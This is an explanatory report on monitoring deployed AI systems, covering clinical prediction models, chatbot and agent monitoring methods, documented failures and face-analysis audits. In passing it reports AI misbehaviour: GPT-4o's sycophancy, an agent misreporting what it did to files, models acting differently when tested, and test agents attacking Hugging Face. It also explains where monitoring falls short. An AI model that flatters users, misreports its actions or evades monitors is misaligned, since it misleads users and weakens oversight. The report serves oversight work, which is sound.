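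Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it look right. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) discusses the choice between palliative care and an attempt to cure. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die whatever doctors do, and they stop trying to cure her, her death will seem to confirm the prediction. The sepsis alert in San Diego could have a milder version of this problem. A patient with organ failure from another cause would meet the study's definition of sepsis if a false alarm led doctors to order a blood culture and a long enough course of antibiotics, and the alert would then count as correct.

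To judge a model fairly, staff have to estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted on its predictions. The most reliable way is to withhold the intervention from some flagged patients at random. This would be unethical if the intervention clearly helps and is available to everyone, but a hospital with too few nurses to phone all the flagged patients could choose whom to call by lottery. Staff could also study patients who missed the call for other reasons, though people who don't answer the phone may be sicker than those who do. If an earlier trial has shown that the calls halve the risk, staff can expect 20 returns instead of 40. With a new model, they can collect results in silent mode, as in San Diego, before anyone acts on its predictions.

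*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations to compare six ways to monitor a readmission model. Each pairs one of three definitions of good performance with either ordinary records or data from deliberate interventions. The choice affects how quickly staff detect a decline, how easily they can interpret it, and which assumptions they have to make. A hospital that reports only "the model's accuracy" therefore leaves out important information, including how it defined good performance and which data it used.

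The VA's figures allow a rough check for this problem. Hospital stays and deaths fell by about 22% among high-scoring veterans and 21% among everyone else. If extra care for high scorers had caused the fall, it should have occurred mainly among them, so such care is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Monitoring chatbots and agents

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor may never report what happened. The developer then cannot check the answer against the outcome, and has to combine methods that each provide partial evidence.

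| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Inputs, outputs and errors | What people do after the conversation | The company that runs the service |
| Human review of a random sample | How common ordinary faults are | Most rare faults | The company that runs the service |
| Automated classifiers | Known kinds of misuse across all traffic | New kinds of misuse, and harm that depends on context | Usually the developer |
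| Model graders | The quality of far more answers than people could read | Faults that the grader also fails to recognise | Developer or deployer |
| Summaries of use | What people use the system for | Users' intentions, and rare uses | Usually the developer |
| Ratings and complaints | Faults that bother users | Faults that users don't notice or report | Whoever runs the app or website |
| Review of agents' actions | What an agent opened, changed or sent | Effects on systems outside the log | Developer, deployer and outside services, each in part |
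| Incident databases | Harms at many different companies | Unreported harms, and how common any harm is | Public bodies, universities and non-profits |

All other monitoring depends on logs. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording inputs, outputs, errors and the state of the system with synchronised timestamps, so that researchers can later reconstruct what happened. For a chatbot, it also helps to record which version of the model gave each answer. Otherwise, an engineer investigating a complaint may test a newer version that no longer makes the mistake.

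No company can have people read millions of conversations, so reviewers read samples, which often miss rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If they read 1,000 and find none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful conversations per million.

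Automated classifiers, which are models trained to recognise particular kinds of content, can check every conversation, but they leave reviewers with many false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Checking them all at two minutes each would take more than 330 hours a day. The developer could raise the threshold to get fewer flags, but would then miss more harmful conversations. Reviewers also have to sample unflagged conversations to learn what the classifier misses.

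Companies judge quality as well as misuse with model graders, which are AI models that score another model's answers against written criteria. Writing the criteria can take a lot of expert time. For Hyperscribe, 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 sets of criteria for 823 test cases, as part of work that took 919 hours. Scoring then cost less than 20 cents per note. The clinicians found treatment plans especially hard to capture, and one complained that the criteria tended to be too generic for some situations.

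*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for Google, notes that AI graders tend to favour long answers and answers from their own model. It recommends using a grader from a different model family and checking its grades against expert judgement. But experts disagree too, and the paper says that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more.

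If experts can agree on which notes in a sample are faulty, the company can use that sample to correct the grader's figures. Suppose the grader marks 8% of notes as faulty. In the sample, it marked 80% of the notes that experts considered faulty and 5% of those they considered sound. If *p* is the true share of faulty notes, then 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.08, so *p* is 4%, half the grader's figure. The company would need to repeat the comparison after any change to the grader or the system, since the 80% and 5% may no longer apply.

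Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also suggest using several independent AI checks to clear low-risk answers automatically and send doubtful ones to clinicians, which leaves clinicians more time for hard cases. But if the checks all miss the same kind of error, clinicians won't see the answers that contain it unless they also review some of the cleared ones.

Developers also want to know what people use a chatbot for without having staff read private conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a tool called Clio for this. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts see the groups, such as requests for help with computer code, but the tool drops any group so small that someone in it might be identified.

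That protection also makes rare uses harder to find, and dangerous uses may well be rare. Rao and colleagues point out other limits, which Clio's designers acknowledge. Clio can't establish what a user intended, so a request for information about poisons may look the same whether it comes from a novelist or someone planning a murder. Its results may not apply to other companies' systems, and chat data don't show all of AI's effects on society.

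Ratings and complaints come from people who may know what the right answer was. The clinician who reported Hyperscribe's mistake about the father's illness had presumably been in the room. But users have to notice a fault and bother to report it, and one participant in NIST's workshops expected pop-up surveys to attract mainly unhappy users. Shah and colleagues analysed 107 comments from three months of Hyperscribe's use. The largest group, 39%, concerned missing or inadequate entries, such as a plan only one sentence long, and 24% included praise. These percentages don't show how often Hyperscribe's notes were wrong, because they exclude notes that nobody commented on. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also doubt that complaints alone are enough.

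Reviewers need to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote, because it might report that it has tidied a folder when it has deleted half of the files. Software can compare the agent's recorded actions with rules, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the company, and alert someone or stop the agent. Monitoring is easier if the designers limit the agent to a small set of actions. Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe, for example, can make only certain kinds of entry in a patient's record. Monitoring is harder when an agent uses many services, because each service may keep its own log and there is no standard way to identify an agent across them. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and reading their written reasoning has become a less dependable way to find out whether they do.

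Incident databases collect reports from many companies, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. Rao and colleagues list three: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. They are open to anyone, so a hospital can learn from a failure at another hospital without seeing its logs. But each database uses its own criteria, and one workshop participant complained that which incidents get recorded depends heavily on news coverage. A rise in reports could therefore mean more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

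Some harms may never produce an incident report. If a recruitment tool gives slightly lower scores to older applicants, thousands of people may lose a small chance of a job, but none of them can tell. Finding such a harm would require data on everyone the tool assessed. *Position*, a paper on government policy by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, proposes linking information about which products contain a model, how people use them, and what incidents and wider effects follow. This could show how many users there are alongside the number of incidents, as registries do for medical devices, but companies would have to share data they now mostly keep to themselves.

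### How this compares with reviewing a doctor

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues compare AI monitoring with how US hospitals review doctors. In *ongoing professional practice evaluation*, a hospital regularly examines figures on each doctor's work, such as complication rates. In *focused professional practice evaluation*, it looks more closely at doctors who are new or whose results cause concern, for example by having a colleague observe them or read their notes. A hospital could similarly review an AI system closely at first, then measure it routinely, and review it closely again after an alarm.

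There could be far more data for monitoring an AI model than for monitoring a surgeon. A surgeon who does 50 operations a year may work for years before a deterioration becomes statistically clear, but hundreds of hospitals may use the same model, and together they could detect a fault within weeks. The fault would also affect patients in all of those hospitals at once. But separate organisations often hold the data on patients and the data on the model. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect developers to track drift and stability while hospitals watch for harm in their own work, so a hospital may see only a few odd cases and the developer none.

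Doctors' skills also tend to change gradually, whereas a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight. In tests of Hyperscribe, the median quality score rose from 83.3% to 94.7% when engineers switched to newer models. A change of this size in either direction would make earlier results a poor guide to current performance. After a major update, it would make sense for a hospital to review the system closely again, as it would a newly hired doctor.

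## How well has monitoring caught failures of AI systems in use?

In most well-documented failures of AI systems, users or outsiders noticed the problem before the developer's own monitoring did. Some failures were discovered within days, and one took about three years. These cases can't show how often monitoring works, because companies seldom disclose faults they catch before their customers do.

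The table lists ten failures. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Hugging Face hosts AI models for download.

| Failure | Began | First noticed | By whom, and how | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model misses most cases | 2018 | By June 2021 | Researchers at a hospital that used it, by checking scores against later diagnoses | New version in 2022, which many hospitals have not adopted |
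| ChatGPT's GPT-4o model flatters users excessively | 25 April 2025 | Within days | Users, from its answers | Withdrawal began on 28 April 2025 |
| Claude: requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Users, from worse answers | 4–18 September 2025 |
| Claude: foreign characters appear in answers | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 2 September 2025 |
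| Claude: the likeliest next word sometimes goes missing | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 4 September | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4–12 September 2025 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Soon afterwards | Users, from worse answers | 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning disappears | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | Users, from forgetful answers | 10 April 2026 |
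| Claude Code: an instruction to be brief harms its work | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | Anthropic, with wider tests while investigating complaints | 20 April 2026 |
| OpenAI: access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | By August | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI told the government on 10 September 2026 |
| OpenAI: agents under test attack Hugging Face | 9 July 2026 | By 16 July | Hugging Face, the target | Attack ended on 13 July; OpenAI traced it on 20 July 2026 |

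Users or outsiders noticed the failure first in six of the ten cases. In three others, Anthropic found the fault itself, but only because complaints had prompted it to look. It is unclear who first noticed the failure in the Medicare case.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and were not in public use. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July, but OpenAI's later incident report gives 11 July as the start date. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI was running the test itself and had no customers' privacy to protect, so the test should have been easier to monitor than a public product.

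OpenAI learned of the access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between one and three months after it happened. The dates alone don't show whether the system involved was in public use.

### A sepsis model that was poor from the start

The longest delay in the table is for the sepsis model that Michigan's hospital paused in April 2020 because it generated too many alerts. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores for 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

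Wong and colleagues measured how well Epic's sepsis model ranked patients, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The model generated alerts for 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Of all the patients with sepsis, only 7% were identified by the model and had not received antibiotics promptly.

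Much of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising sepsis that doctors are already treating. The Michigan team excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh considers Epic's definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients, though he does not call the company's analysis wrong.

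To find this problem, someone had to compare the model with an independent standard. Monitoring for drift would not have revealed it, because the model had not got worse. The comparison didn't require years of data. The study's confidence interval for the AUC, based on ten and a half months of patients, ran from 0.62 to 0.64. With a single month of patients, the interval would have been about three times as wide, still narrow enough to rule out 0.76. Any large hospital that checked could have discovered the problem soon after it started using the model.

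Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, including Michigan's, while the old version ran silently alongside it. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

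The new version is better, but the comparison may overstate the improvement. As in San Diego, live alerts could have prompted the tests and treatment that the study used to identify sepsis. But the share of patients who met the definition did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The old version's scores also varied widely between hospitals, so one hospital's results may not hold elsewhere, and staff at a hospital where it scored 0.84 would have had little reason to complain.

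Staff would still face many false alarms, with 21 to 35 alerts at the same thresholds for every case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Measured accuracy also depends on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when researchers scored each hospital stay as a whole, but only 0.62 when they scored each prediction separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

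In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of the sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Poor performance was not limited to the sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic models and found lower and more variable performance than Epic had reported.

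### Faults in Claude

Anthropic can correct a fault much faster than Epic can, because it can change Claude for all users without waiting for each customer to install a new version. But it has to find the fault first, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how that took most of a month.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began sending 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, where they got worse answers. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the ones it always gets. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they shared work between servers, which accidentally sent far more requests to the wrong ones, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. By then two other faults had started. One put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers,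 and the other sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also affected different models at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers, although it had enough information to suspect the change.

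Some users may have been able to notice the fault more easily than Anthropic could from its averages. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests probably went there too, so a few people got bad answers repeatedly while the average for all users barely changed. Anthropic might have found the fault sooner if it had compared the quality of answers from different groups of servers.

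Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar experience in spring 2026. The first problem began on 4 March, when Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it respond faster. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

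The second was a programming error. An update on 26 March should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later step of the session, which removed Claude's record of why it had made earlier changes to the user's code. Human reviewers, automated tests and staff who used the product all missed the error. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce the error. The company took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

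On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing had found no harm. User complaints about other faults led it to run wider tests, and performance fell by 3% on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

All three problems arose in Claude Code and related products. The service that supplies the model worked normally, so checks on that service alone could not have revealed them.

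These accounts come from the company that made the mistakes and cover only the faults it chose to explain. They are still more detailed than most companies' accounts, which is one reason six of the table's ten rows are about Claude. The number of rows doesn't show which company's systems fail most often.

### How many checks a rare failure needs

Even careful monitoring can miss a change in a rare failure. Suppose 0.1% of an AI system's answers are seriously wrong, and staff check random samples and plot the results on a control chart. With *n* answers in each sample and a usual failure rate *p*, the upper limit at three standard deviations is:

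*p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the failure rate doubles, the average result will reach this limit only when 3√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) is no larger than *p*. This means:

*n* ≥ 9(1 − *p*) / *p*

If one answer in 1,000 normally fails (*p* = 0.001), the sample size *n* has to be at least 8,991, or about 9,000 answers. A sample of that size would normally contain nine failures, and the limit would be 18 failures. If the failure rate doubled, staff would find 18 on average, so they would still miss the change about half the time. They would need about 17,500 answers to have an 80% chance of catching it in one sample.

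Reading 9,000 answers at two minutes each takes 300 hours. The number needed rises as failures get rarer, from about 900 if the usual rate is 1% to about 90,000 if it is 0.01%. A CUSUM would make better use of the results, but there would still be few failures to add up, because a doubling from 0.1% produces on average one extra failure in 1,000 checked answers.

A popular chatbot gives 9,000 answers in very little time, so the hard part is checking them. Automated classifiers can do that, but their mistakes add noise. The classifier in the earlier example catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. If the true failure rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share of answers it flags would rise only from 1.09% to 1.19%. By the same reasoning as before, it would have to check about 110,000 answers for the average result to reach the limit. A service with millions of users could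 easily check that many. But the chart would look almost the same if the classifier instead began wrongly flagging 1.1% of good answers, and only human reviewers could tell which change had happened.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why Anthropic's first fault was hard to see. Suppose 5% of Claude's answers normally disappoint users, and the fault spoiled the answer to every misdirected request, raising that share by 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic would need to check about 6,700 answers for the average result to reach the limit. If only a tenth of the misdirected requests got a noticeably worse answer, the increase would be 0.08 points and the company would need to check about 670,000. These figures are illustrations, because Anthropic has not published the share of answers that normally disappoint users or the share of misdirected requests that got noticeably worse answers.

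### Reports about AI medical devices

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI.

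Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, account for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but in their own table the four types of product with the most reports account for only 82%. Either way, most AI devices have few reports or none. As with voluntary reports about drugs, a low count does not show that a product is safe, and a conscientious company may report more than a careless one.

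The date of the event is missing from 32% of the reports, compared with about 22% for other devices. Without it, nobody can calculate how long a problem took to notice. The categories can also mislead. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose meter, but the people who reported them did not blame the meter. A heart test that wrongly cleared a patient because of an analyst's mistake was reported as an injury.

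A more basic problem is that some AI failures do not show up in any single patient. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device is clearly wrong about the group, but any one healthy patient could be among the 20% expected not to have the disease. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA's system does not let anyone report drift as an event. Doctors may also ignore a device they find useless instead of reporting it.

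Recalls, in which a company corrects a device or takes it off the market, show problems that such reports can miss. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days on the market. Some faults were probably present from the first day and others arose later, so this figure doesn't measure how long faults took to detect.

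Ren and colleagues searched for each device in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither. The companies may have found those faults through their own tests or complaints that never reached a public database. If so, their monitoring worked better than the public record suggests. But the search relied on device and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some reports.

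Recalls were about ten times as common among devices that appeared in either source (21 of 77, or 27%) as among those that appeared in neither (22 of 826, or 2.7%). The reports may be a weaker warning than this suggests, because part of the link is circular. A European safety notice is a manufacturer's own announcement that it is correcting something, so the notice and the recall can come from the same decision. Companies recalled six of the 36 devices that appeared only in MAUDE (17%). That rate is still well above 2.7%, but it is based on small numbers.

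*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route. Early recalls could mean that companies noticed faults quickly, or that they released devices with faults that better testing would have found. When the study ended, 59% of the recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. A recall can stay open after a company has repaired most of the devices, so these figures don't show how many patients were still at risk.

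### Failures missing from the record

Any list of documented failures leaves out those that nobody has noticed yet, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose one failure begins every month for two years, and half are noticed after one month and the other half after three years. A list made at the end of the two years will include only the failures noticed quickly, so the average delay will appear to be one month. The true average is 18.5 months.

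Public lists also leave out many failures that monitoring caught early. If Anthropic's tests had stopped the instruction to be brief before 16 April, few people outside the company would have heard of it. These omissions would make users and outsiders appear to find failures first more often than they do. Rao and colleagues found complaints, both from participants and in papers, about how little information organisations share about incidents, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many such failures are missing from the lists.

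The two omissions have opposite effects on how good monitoring looks. A count of known cases can't show which is larger, but some kinds of failure are more likely than others to go unnoticed. For example, Claude's users could see Thai characters in an English answer, but a patient whose sepsis the model missed would not have known that the hospital was using a model.

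## Does feedback change AI systems and the companies that run them?

Feedback does change AI systems, and a willing developer can sometimes act on it within hours. The evidence that it changes companies is weaker. After researchers published the error rates of three face-analysis products, all three companies improved their products within months, but a later test found large gaps on a task that the audits had not covered. Average scores on an index of AI companies' openness rose in 2024, then fell in 2025. Feedback can also make a system worse, as OpenAI discovered when it trained ChatGPT partly on users' ratings.

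### From a finding to a fix

A developer that knows about a fault can respond in several ways, which differ in speed and in what else they might break.

| Response | Speed | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the model's instructions | Hours (ChatGPT, April 2025) | Answers in unrelated conversations |
| Add a filter or monitor | Quick if it needs only a new rule, slower if engineers have to build it | Harmless work that it blocks by mistake |
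| Train the model further | 66 to 190 days (three face-analysis products) | Unrelated behaviour |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About 24 hours (ChatGPT, April 2025) | Improvements that arrived with the fault |
| Withdraw the system | Quick if the developer runs it, slow or impossible if customers have their own copies | The work of everyone who relies on it |

A chatbot's system prompt is text from its developer that it processes before the user's message. A sentence added to this text takes effect at once, but it affects every conversation. For example, Anthropic's instruction to be brief made Claude Code worse at coding.

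A filter doesn't change the model, so it can't damage the model's other abilities, but the fault reappears whenever the filter misses it. Further training can remove the fault itself, but its effects are hard to confine because the same parameters produce all of the model's answers. For example, training a model to be more polite might also make it less willing to disagree.

A rollback is safer, since the developer already knows how the old version behaves, but it only helps if the old version was better. Epic's sepsis model was poor from the start, so hospitals had no good version to return to.

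### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from training. OpenAI gives a model a prompt, scores its responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

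Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought user ratings had probably made this worse, because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are:

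- frank answer: 0.8 − 0.2*w*
- flattering answer: 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one when the weight *w* is above 0.5. Suppose *w* starts at 0.3 and two planned changes would each raise it by 0.15. Engineers who test either change alone get a weight of 0.45, and the frank answer still scores higher. With both changes the weight is 0.6, and the model learns to flatter.

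OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it, and most of the results were good. Its automated tests of behaviour showed no cause for alarm. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release mainly checked for harm by malicious users and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

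Some of the experts who test each model by hand gave the only warning, saying that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over their impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just trained the model to improve. In another example of Goodhart's law, a model trained to please users will tend to do well in a test of whether users are pleased, even if its answers have got worse.

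OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff watched early use and users' comments, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode. The problem could have affected many people in even a few days. OpenAI did not estimate how many acted on bad advice.

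The company also announced changes to its procedures:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

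The first change addresses the decision that went wrong, but all of the changes were promises made within a week of the rollback. Judging whether they worked would require knowing how often testers' doubts have since delayed a release and how many faults still reached users.

### What approval can't measure

The update changed several things at once, so the episode does not prove that users' ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI could test this by training two versions that differ only in the ratings signal. There is still good reason to suspect the ratings, because people rate an answer soon after reading it, when they know whether they liked it but often not whether it was right.

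In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice has consequences the user can see. Someone who quits a job because a chatbot praised a hopeless business plan may be less satisfied a year later. But a person who enjoys flattery may keep enjoying it, so long-term satisfaction is still an imperfect guide to whether the answers are good.

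To measure sycophancy without asking whether users are pleased, a developer can ask the model each of a set of factual questions twice, once as a user who states the right answer and once as a user who states a wrong one, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. An A/B test cannot show this, because each user sees only one version of the conversation.

Ratings are still useful for finding faults because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Reviewers could read a sample of the conversations that users disliked, along with some they liked, and identify any faults before engineers use the conversations in training. This is slower and more expensive than training on the ratings directly, but it prevents a thumbs-down from counting as evidence of a bad answer when the user just didn't want to hear it.

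### Naming the makers of face-analysis software

Outsiders who can't retrain a company's model can still publish how it performs. In May 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that predict a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++. Their study, *Gender Shades*, used portraits of members of parliament, with similar numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three products made errors most often on darker-skinned women.

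The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

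| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

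IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The companies seem to have done this mainly by training on more varied photographs.

This comparison is much weaker than a randomised trial. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their products could have started out worse and improved just as much. The researchers also did not choose these two companies at random. They added Amazon after learning that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so Kairos had also received a kind of feedback. With three companies in one group and two in the other, a single unusual company could change the result.

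The audit probably had an effect, though. All three companies released better versions within about six months of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they did. The largest improvement was for the group the audit had highlighted, although that group also had the most room to improve. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not covered, had error rates in 2018 much like those of the three audited companies before the audit.

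The companies could not have trained on the test photographs, because the researchers had not shared them. But the published study described the set well enough for someone to build a similar one, so performance on other kinds of photograph may have improved less. The results also depend on who measures them. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, compared with 17.0% in the re-audit, because it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. A re-audit by the same people using the same method avoids this problem.

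### Companies fix what auditors measure

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports a third test, run in October 2019, after researchers had named Amazon too. It covered products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, using 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities. Nobody had publicly audited Clarifai before. The researchers tested how well the products guessed age as well as gender, and counted an age as correct if it was within eight years.

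| Company | Earlier public audits of gender classification | Gap on gender | Gap on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2017 and 2018 | 0.3 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 2018 | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | None | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Amazon's gap on gender was 31.4 points in August 2018 and 0.5 points 14 months later, after it released a new version. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the two tests used different photographs and the second used photographs of celebrities. But the celebrity photographs were hard enough to reveal a gap in Clarifai's product. Clarifai's result also makes it less likely that the whole industry was improving at the same rate without audits.

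Microsoft's and Amazon's products still had large gaps between groups when estimating age, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Photographs of the same person resemble each other, but even if the correlation between them were 0.3, the 400 photographs in each group would be equivalent to about 60 independent ones, and a gap of 29 points would still be more than three standard errors. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may only encourage companies to fix the tasks that auditors test.

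The explanation is less certain. Age is harder to guess than gender, and nobody had measured the age gap earlier, so it may have been shrinking too. Clarifai was wrong about the age of nearly half of all the faces, so its smaller gap isn't a sign of better software.

Raji and colleagues also question whether the companies improved the right thing. Software that sorts faces into male and female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed, and lower error rates can make it easier to sell. Some companies later did more than correct errors. In June 2020, during protests about racism in policing, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. The protests are the more obvious cause, but campaigners had been citing the audit in letters to companies and government agencies.

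A response as clear as the one to *Gender Shades* may be unusual. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that AI audits rarely hold organisations to account, partly because auditors look at a model's outputs and not at the organisation that produced the model. Raji and colleagues make a similar point and cite research from Australia and Malaysia in which companies paid more of their taxes after auditors began examining their procedures as well as their accounts.

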